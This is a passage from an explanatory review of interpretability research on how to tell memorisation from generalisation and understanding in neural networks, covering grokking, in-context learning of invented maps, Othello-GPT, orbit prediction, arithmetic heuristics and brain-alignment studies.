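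That study also suggests that verbatim recitation is easier to separate from a model's other abilities. Eichin and colleagues identified the parameters that contributed most to memorising a set of passages and zeroed a tiny fraction of them. The models then stopped reciting the passages but predicted other text about as well as before. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' results, because reciting a passage doesn't involve an intermediate step such as identifying Adam's mentor. The team leaves open whether its findings apply to mislabelled data.

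Yan and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for a switch in a larger model that had probably memorised right answers. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to good reasoning, including rewards for wrong answers. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose. During training, the model became better at predicting the benchmark's answers but worse at predicting the full text of the questions and answers.

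The team copied activations from the retrained model into the original one and found that MLP activations up to about layer 20 restored many of the right answers, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. A Llama model that showed no sign of having memorised the benchmark did not behave this way. Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of stored answers and that the model bypasses reasoning.

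The evidence that the model retrieves answers is better than the evidence that it skips computing them. The team treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before the extra training and right afterwards, but some answers may have improved for other reasons, such as better formatting. Finding the layers that trigger retrieval also doesn't show that the model stopped computing the answer elsewhere.

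An example from Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that recall and computation can operate together in a commercial model, even when the answer is right. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They traced a two-step path through features for Texas, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the output. But they found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful ones, so we don't know how often the two processes occur together.

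## Can activations show a model learning, in training or from a prompt?

Most of the detectors described so far compare different inputs in a finished model, and those inputs often differ in topic, length or difficulty as well as in whether the model has seen them. Another approach is to measure the model's activations on the same input before and after it learns something relevant. Because the input stays the same, it can't explain any change in the activations. The injection test by He and colleagues worked this way, as did Bloechle and colleagues' brain scans before and after practice.

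Activations can still change between the two measurements for reasons other than the learning being tested. Further training alters how a model processes all text, and a word late in a prompt has more text before it than the same word near the start. A good experiment therefore also measures activations at the same two points for inputs the model had no chance to learn about.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, in 2022, in small transformers trained on simple mathematical tasks.

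*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens inside one such network. The network's task was addition modulo 113, where the numbers return to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon fitted its training sums perfectly but did badly on the others until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times.

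The finished network adds numbers by adding angles, much as you can with the 12 numbers on a clock. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°. Since 120° is 4 o'clock, 9 + 7 = 4 on a clock.

The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

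For the clock sum, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5, the cosine of 120°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every answer c by calculating cos(a + b − c). On the clock, the right answer, 4, scores cos 0° = 1, while 5 scores 0.87 and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so their scores would be almost equal. The network avoids this by using five circles at once, on which adding 1 turns the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these 3.2° steps. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2.

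Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better.

### Watching the method form

The team then used the five frequencies to follow the network through training. They calculated two versions of its loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability:

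- Restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the network gets better at adding angles.
- Excluded loss is the error on the training sums when the five frequencies are missing. It stays low if the network has memorised those sums and rises if it has come to rely on adding angles.

| Times through the training data | Error on training sums | Error on new sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
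|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle period, the error hardly changed on either training sums or new ones, but the network was gradually switching from recalling memorised answers to calculating them. An accuracy test would not have shown this. The network had largely learned to calculate before its accuracy on new sums rose, and the sudden rise came as it lost the memorised answers.

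Excluded loss also separates recalled answers from computed ones when both are right, which the logit lens can't do if recall and computation favour the same digit. Excluded loss works here because the team knew exactly how the network computed its answers. But they found the five frequencies by studying the trained network, so they could not have used these measures to predict what it would learn. They also say the measures don't predict when grokking will happen.

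The change seems to depend on weight decay, which favours solutions with smaller weights. Memorising the sums took larger weights than adding angles, so weight decay eroded the memorised solution once the network could add angles. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar technique. When it had enough training data, it learned the training sums and the new ones at the same time.

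*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a quite different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism for addition. Someone using a measure designed for one mechanism might wrongly conclude that a network using another had only memorised.

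### How varied the neurons' activity is

A more general measure would not require researchers to know the network's method in advance. Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022), in *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, looked for one in how varied neurons' activity is. They distinguished heuristic memorisation, in which a network learns a shortcut that happens to work on its training data, from example-level memorisation, in which it learns the answers to individual examples.

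They used two measures. The first is the entropy of each neuron across many inputs, whereas Brzezinka measured entropy across many neurons on one input. If we sort a neuron's activations into four ranges, the entropy is 2 bits when the inputs are spread evenly over all four and zero when they all fall in one. The second is mutual information, which is how much one neuron's activity reveals about another's. Two neurons that always switch together between two equally common ranges share 1 bit, while two independent neurons share none.

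The team created a shortcut by colouring images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 were green and belonged to one category, while those from 5 to 9 were red and belonged to the other, so a network could classify them by colour alone. The more training images followed this rule, the lower the neurons' entropy and the higher their mutual information. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise one by one, showed the opposite pattern. A shortcut may let many neurons do the same job, whereas memorising individual examples requires many separate distinctions.

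Bansal and colleagues also used the measures to rank networks by how well they generalised, and compared these rankings with those from labelled tests. Kendall's rank correlation, which is read much like Spearman's, was 0.80 to 1.00 for networks with planted shortcuts and 0.60 to 1.00 for those with shuffled labels. For networks that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, where gender was a naturally occurring shortcut, the correlation was only 0.07 to 0.60.

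A network that generalises well lies between the two extremes, which makes a single reading hard to interpret. If entropy falls, the network may be memorising fewer examples or relying more on a shortcut. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that a user needs a network already known to generalise or some idea of which kind of memorisation to expect. Values from networks of different sizes also aren't comparable. The measures describe a whole network, so they can't show how it reached a particular answer.

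### Routes through a larger model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for signs that a large language model is still learning something general after its training error has levelled off. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers can therefore record a text's route through the model as a list of expert numbers.

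The team compared routes by counting the changes needed to turn one list of experts into the other. If one text mainly uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in successive layers and another uses 3, 2 and 5, the distance between them is 1. They also measured how consistent each text's route was from one layer to the next.

They applied these measures to ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during training, using training texts in four subjects. After the model's error on a group of texts had levelled off, the routes of those texts continued to become more alike. The change was greatest in the early layers, while in the final layer the routes moved further apart. The team then compared the measures with the model's accuracy on benchmarks in the same subjects, after a little extra training to help it follow instructions. The table shows the correlations:

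| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Consistency of each route | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Error on training text | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Error on held-out text | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

These high correlations use only the copies of the model saved after accuracy began to rise. Judging from the reported rank correlations, some subjects had only four or five such copies. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated over so few points, even if neither affects the other.

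The distance between the routes of mathematics texts and code texts went up and down during training rather than falling steadily. A general convergence of all routes therefore does not alone explain why the routes within each subject became more alike. The team reports no similar check for the consistency measure.

It is less clear that the model was moving from memorisation to generalisation. Li and colleagues count a text as memorised once the model's error on it becomes low and stays low. But OLMoE saw most of its training data only about once, so its error on a text could become low and stay low before it had trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might call this generalisation.

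Their evidence of grokking has a similar weakness. They grouped benchmark questions by the point in training after which the model consistently answered them correctly, so accuracy on each group was bound to jump at about that point. The delay between learning a group of texts and improving on related questions could still be real, but the sharpness of the improvement is weak evidence of grokking.

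The study also includes a mathematical argument that simpler routing should improve generalisation. The argument assumes the router is fixed while the experts learn, but the experiment is about routes that change. Most models have no router, and the team leaves finding an equivalent measure for them to future work.

### Recognising a task or learning a new one

A model can also learn temporarily from a prompt. Given a few examples of a task, it can often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

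A model that does well from examples in a prompt may also be relying on something it already knew. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, where the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, from task learning, where it learns a new connection between inputs and labels. If a prompt contained film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", a model could recognise the task and do well even if the labels were random. If the labels were "@" and "#" instead, it would have to learn from the examples which symbol went with which kind of review.

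Pan and colleagues tested three families of language model on a range of classification tasks. The models had some success through recognition alone, but recognition did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared in larger models and improved steadily with more examples. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

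To study task learning, researchers therefore need a task the model can't have seen before. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, used abstract rules that apply to arbitrary tokens. The attention heads that carry out such a rule were already working before the model became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to ten. When Wessel copied activations from prompts with more examples into prompts with only one, accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. As with grokking, the internal change began before the behaviour improved much.

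### Familiar words on an invented map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave models a grid of words to learn. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random in four rows of four. They then walked randomly around the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave the model the resulting list of words without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict a word that could come next, which meant any neighbour of the current one.

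At intervals along the list, the team averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances. They plotted these averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 16 points gradually formed a grid that matched the invented one. When the team put words on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" stayed close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but moved to opposite sides of the ring in a later one.

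To measure the fit between the activations and the map, the team used Dirichlet energy:

E = sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ|² over all pairs of neighbouring words

Suppose the map is a line from "apple" to "bird" to "milk", and each activation is a single number. If the three activations are 0, 5 and 1, the energy is (0 − 5)² + (5 − 1)² = 41. If they change to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. The energy would also fall if all the activations became identical, but the plots show that this didn't happen. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly.

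A structure that a model learns from its prompt doesn't necessarily replace what it already knew. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, then prompted a model with the sequence of days visited on a random walk around the ring. The first two principal components of the activations still showed the usual order of the week, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled order. The model nevertheless did well at predicting a valid next day once it had seen enough of the walk.

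People seem to learn such maps in a similar way. Park and colleagues cite fMRI studies in which volunteers saw pictures in an order set by a random walk on a hidden map, and activity in and around the hippocampus came to reflect that map.

### Could copying explain the map?

A model could do this task without any map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, the model can predict "bird" the next time it reads "apple", and it will always be right. Park and colleagues calculated how quickly accuracy should rise if the model copied a word's neighbours after seeing the word once or twice. Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then much faster.

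But real copying may be less efficient than that calculation assumes. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the copying explanation by disabling parts of the model. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about each word to the word after it. Induction heads then use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text.

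Llama normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words by the end of a long walk. This fell to about 40% when Arditi disabled the 32 strongest induction heads. Disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 30%, while disabling 32 other heads chosen at random lowered it only to about 85%.

The effect on the map was different. The grid was still visible without the induction heads, but it broke up without the previous-token heads. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation comes to include a little of all its neighbours:

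new activation of a word = its own activation + average activation of its neighbours

Arditi applied this formula once to 16 lists of random numbers, and a clear grid appeared. A map-like pattern can therefore arise without any process that works out the map. But Arditi points out that the toy calculation does not explain why the grid appears only after many words, when previous-token heads are active from the start of the list. It also leaves out the way real attention heads transform the information they copy.

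In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama does more than copy. They mixed stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring that used the same 16 words. When the mixture was equal, the activations contained maps of both the grid and the ring in separate directions, whereas the team would expect copying to produce a single blend. Applying Arditi's formula to the same mixture would help check that expectation. The team's energy measure is less convincing than their plots, because a better fit should have lowered it, but for the ring it rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828.

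The team also transferred the final activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. In late layers, this almost completely switched the model's predictions to the grid, including connections that had never appeared in the ring prompt. But the model could have copied those connections from the grid prompt before the transfer, so this result doesn't rule out copying.

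Steering gives better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the average difference between grid and ring activations from one set of prompts and added it to the activations from other prompts. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Connections missing from the prompt remained much harder to produce. They conclude that the model probably uses both copying and some representation of the overall map.

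### A map the model doesn't use

If a model has learned a map, it should be able to use the map for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models a random walk followed by several pairs of words two steps apart in the same direction. The models then had to apply this rule to a new word. They could not copy the answer from the walk, because words two steps apart never appeared next to each other in it.

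The models' activations matched the map, but the models answered correctly only about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid and generally less often on larger maps. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". The models did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so they could usually work out the rule. The map was also less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

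Adding demonstrations to the prompt can help models use the map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with its own random walk, arrangement of fruit names on the grid and solved examples. None of them revealed the arrangement in the final question, but accuracy on that question rose in all nine models tested.

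A probe predicted which words were neighbours equally well however many demonstrations came first, so the models had apparently formed the map just as well without them. To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the directions that carried it and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The extra damage was greater when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models were relying on the map more. The researchers note that this explains only part of the improvement, since the demonstrations may also have taught the models shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely answers.

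The demonstrations also changed where the map was stored. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed to read it from prompts without them, although a newly trained probe could. A researcher who used one fixed probe throughout could have wrongly concluded that the model formed the map only when given demonstrations.

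## Do these internal differences track understanding?

Language models can form a map of an invented grid and still do badly when they have to use it. Whether such a model understands the grid depends on what we mean by understanding. Philosophers disagree about that, but several of their accounts suggest tests that researchers can run.

### Three possible tests

The simplest test of understanding is success on altered cases. Someone who understands a riddle notices when a change of wording removes the trick. This test needs no access to activations, but in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that behaviour is enough. He imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that could seem intelligent while only looking up its replies in an enormous table.

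Researchers can also look for an internal model of the domain, such as the positions of the pieces in a game, and alter it to check that the output depends on it. A more demanding test is whether the network applies a compact principle across many cases. A network that learned modular addition did this by adding angles.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a version of these last two tests. They start from a common view in philosophy that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they describe three levels:

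- Conceptual understanding means having one feature that responds to the same thing in many forms. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When Anthropic greatly amplified it, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding means connecting such features into facts, or keeping track of a changing situation.
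- Principled understanding means having a general procedure that produces the individual facts.

On this account, recall can involve understanding. A model that links its feature for Michael Jordan to basketball has some state-of-the-world understanding, even though it retrieves the fact from memory.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, critics such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet argue that language models mostly combine heuristics or templates from training, whereas real intelligence requires working out new rules when a problem demands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a stored procedure can still embody an understanding of the cases it covers.

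### A board inside a model

Their main example of an internal model is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li's team trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network never saw a board or the rules. In Othello, each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square. Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves when the team trained it without any games that began with one of the openings, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games.

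Li's team trained probes that read the contents of the board's squares from the network's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed a disc's colour in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, so its output depends on an internal representation of the board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were less impressed by how models handle the same game. They argue that a model that has really learned the board should rely on it when learning a new task. To test this, they gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained their models further on 100 labelled examples. Different move sequences can lead to the same board, so a model that relies on the board should give those sequences the same label.

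A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. On a second measure, which checks whether the model treats different boards differently, training lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62. In four other kinds of network, training raised the first score but lowered the second.

The models seem to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When trained to reconstruct the board, they often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which were all their original task had required.

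These results are compatible with Li's. The intervention shows that a network uses its board to predict moves, while the labelling test shows that it may not use the board for anything else. A model could also fail the labelling test because it learned an easier shortcut during further training on only 100 examples, even though the board was available.

### Ordinary, impossible and nonsensical events

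In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that language models represent what can and can't happen in everyday life, which is much harder to model than a board with 64 squares. For example, chilling a drink with ice is common, with snow unlikely, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical.

These categories differ in more than likelihood. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of many of the sentences, people rated impossible and nonsensical events as about equally unlikely but could still tell them apart.

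For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations at the full stops of matching sentences. This gave them a direction, which they used to classify pairs of sentences from other collections. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions did at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, an article from Brown University about the study, reports roughly 85% accuracy in telling unlikely events from impossible ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

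Some of the test sentences rule out simple shortcuts. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a classifier can't separate them by vocabulary. In other pairs, the nonsensical sentence sounded more natural than the sensible one. For example, one had research funded by a microscope, and its sensible counterpart had it funded by a traveller. The directions still distinguished the two sentences in these pairs, but sentence probabilities were higher for the nonsensical one.

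The team also asked whether activations reflect human uncertainty. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from an event's position along three of the directions, how many people would put it in each category. The classifier never trained on the event it had to predict. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| "Someone is about to..." | People who called it possible | Prediction from activations | Prediction from sentence probability |
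|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The team picked these examples, but activations also gave better predictions across the full datasets. Lepori told Neuroscience News that when people split evenly, the models also assigned a probability of roughly 50%. That probability actually came from the classifier, which was trained on people's answers. The activations contain information that predicts human disagreement, but the model itself may not estimate that disagreement.

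It is less clear whether the models' output depends on these directions. When the team added them to the activations of two models, the text became more surprising in the expected order, from unlikely to impossible to nonsensical. The team calls this evidence preliminary. They report no comparison with random directions, and any larger disturbance might make text more surprising.

The study is good evidence that models represent plausibility, not just how common a sentence is. It doesn't show that they represent why fire can't chill a drink. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing this with sentences that break different physical laws.

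### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law that also applied to much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would acquire this law. They trained one on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

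They then trained the model further to predict forces. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly. In a larger test, they used software to search for a formula that matched the model's force predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The software found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

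The larger test is somewhat unfair. A planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so its positions reveal almost nothing about the strength of the force on it, whereas the comparison model received the masses directly. But this can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the team removed the effect of mass by rescaling the forces in each orbit. The team also got a nonsensical formula for pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal more about those masses.

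A follow-up study suggests that the model's design was partly responsible. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many recent positions the model could see, then used linear probes to look for two kinds of information:

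| Positions the model could see | Shape of the orbit, R² | Gravitational force, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The model seems to have fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions. When it was given only two positions, its activations encoded the force almost exactly, but its long-range predictions were worse. A model that fails a test for Newton's law may therefore have learned a different compact principle.

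The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. If the time step is short, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model that predicts accurately from two positions has in effect computed the acceleration, which equals the force in these simulations. So restricting the model to two positions may explain most of the result. As with any probe, the results also don't show that the model used the information.

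Liu and colleagues don't count fitting an ellipse as scientific understanding, however accurate the predictions are. They speculate that only a model that has learned the underlying law would work in situations far outside its training data, but they didn't test this.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Larger language models don't seem to do arithmetic by a single principle either. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models solve problems such as 226 − 68, and provided the evidence for the "bag of heuristics" that Belinkov described.

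Patching experiments on Llama 3 8B showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the final token. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to get most problems right.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. To see how such rules can combine, suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160. If each neuron adds one point, the correct answer, 158, gets three points, and no other number gets more than two.

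The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. That figure depends on how closely a neuron has to fit a rule, and they accepted an overlap of about 60%.

A rule about answers between 150 and 180 applies to many subtractions, so the model can answer ones it never saw in training. This is not recall in the usual sense, although the rules are also stored patterns. No single rule amounts to subtraction, and the model gets the right answer only if enough rules happen to point to it. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither memorisation nor a robust algorithm.

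The network that learned modular addition also combines several calculations, one for each of its five circles, but all five follow the same formula and together cover every possible sum. Llama uses thousands of neurons with different rules, and about 45% of the neurons important for each operation are not important for the other three.

We could say that Llama partly understands arithmetic, since its rules reflect real regularities in numbers. People also estimate answers and check last digits. But someone who has learned long subtraction can fall back on a method that works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues examined only problems that the models solved correctly, with numbers up to about 1,000.

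Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of sophisticated and shallow mechanisms that operate at the same time. In their view, a model may contain a sound general procedure that shallower ones sometimes override. Such a model can therefore pass a test for understanding on one question and fail it on the next.

### Comparing models with people's brains

If we can't agree on what to look for inside a model, we might compare it with people who understand the task. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned new video games in an fMRI scanner. Players had to discover what the coloured objects on a simple grid did. The models received the objects' colours and positions as text.

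The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, far fewer than networks that learned each game by trial and error. But the models solved only 11% to 65% of the levels, compared with 75% for people. The conditions differed slightly, since people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had a limited number of steps.

Later wins on the same level are more revealing than the first. People took a median of 32 steps for these, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route, detours included, even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. The larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

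For the brain comparison, the team gave the models the same game states that 21 of the players had seen, then used the models' activations to predict those players' fMRI signals. In visual areas, the correlation between predicted and actual signals was about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best models, and below 0.015 for the networks that learned by trial and error. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. But fMRI signals are noisy, and the team could not estimate the highest possible correlation because no two people played the same game in the same way.

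Untrained copies of the models scored less than a sixth as much, so the models' design alone does not explain the match. The team also accounted separately for button presses, the choice of game and the passing of time, and these did not fully explain it either.

But Botos and colleagues conclude that the match reflects the current state of the game rather than learning or planning. They recorded the activations before the models wrote any reasoning. Neither adding advice about the games nor removing 90% of the earlier observations made much difference. The model that best matched the brain scans was not the best player.

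In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied people playing Atari-style games and varied whether the models' prompts focused on reasoning or on action. In models built to choose actions, the action prompts contributed much more to the match with brain activity. The prompt therefore affects this match, but a prompt about reasoning doesn't guarantee that the activations reflect reasoning.

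Similarity between a model's activations and a person's brain activity can show that both register some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way. Inferring understanding from that similarity would be another reverse inference. Better evidence would come from signals that change when a player works out a rule. Researchers could compare the player's brain activity on the same screen before and after the discovery, and check whether a model's activations change in a similar way.

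### Solving problems that nobody had solved

For some questions, behaviour alone can now rule out recall of the answer. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles this decades-old problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform the points of a space in a regular way. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, moves most points but keeps every point of its axis on that axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a generalisation of ordinary space, must similarly keep the points of some closed subspace, other than the single point zero and the whole space, within that subspace.

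Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample, an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have recalled the solution from its training data. The worry about Blockhead doesn't apply in this case either, because nobody could have put the answer in the table. A probe for familiarity couldn't establish either point.

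The model may still have recalled parts of the proof. Mathematicians had already found similar counterexamples in other kinds of space, and new proofs usually rely on known theorems and techniques. The way the parts fit together must be new, and this matters most on the view that understanding means grasping connections. But a system could also find such a combination by trying many and checking each one, and the finished proof wouldn't show how much of the work was trial and error.

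In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a September 2026 declaration, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems but regard solutions as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The declaration is about the purpose of mathematics rather than the inner workings of models, but the distinction between solving a problem and understanding it applies to both. A proof can be correct even if whoever produced it can't explain why it works or use its ideas elsewhere.

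Researchers could test for that kind of understanding by asking which step of the proof fails under a weaker assumption, or whether the same construction settles a related problem. If the proof is new, the model can't have memorised those answers either.
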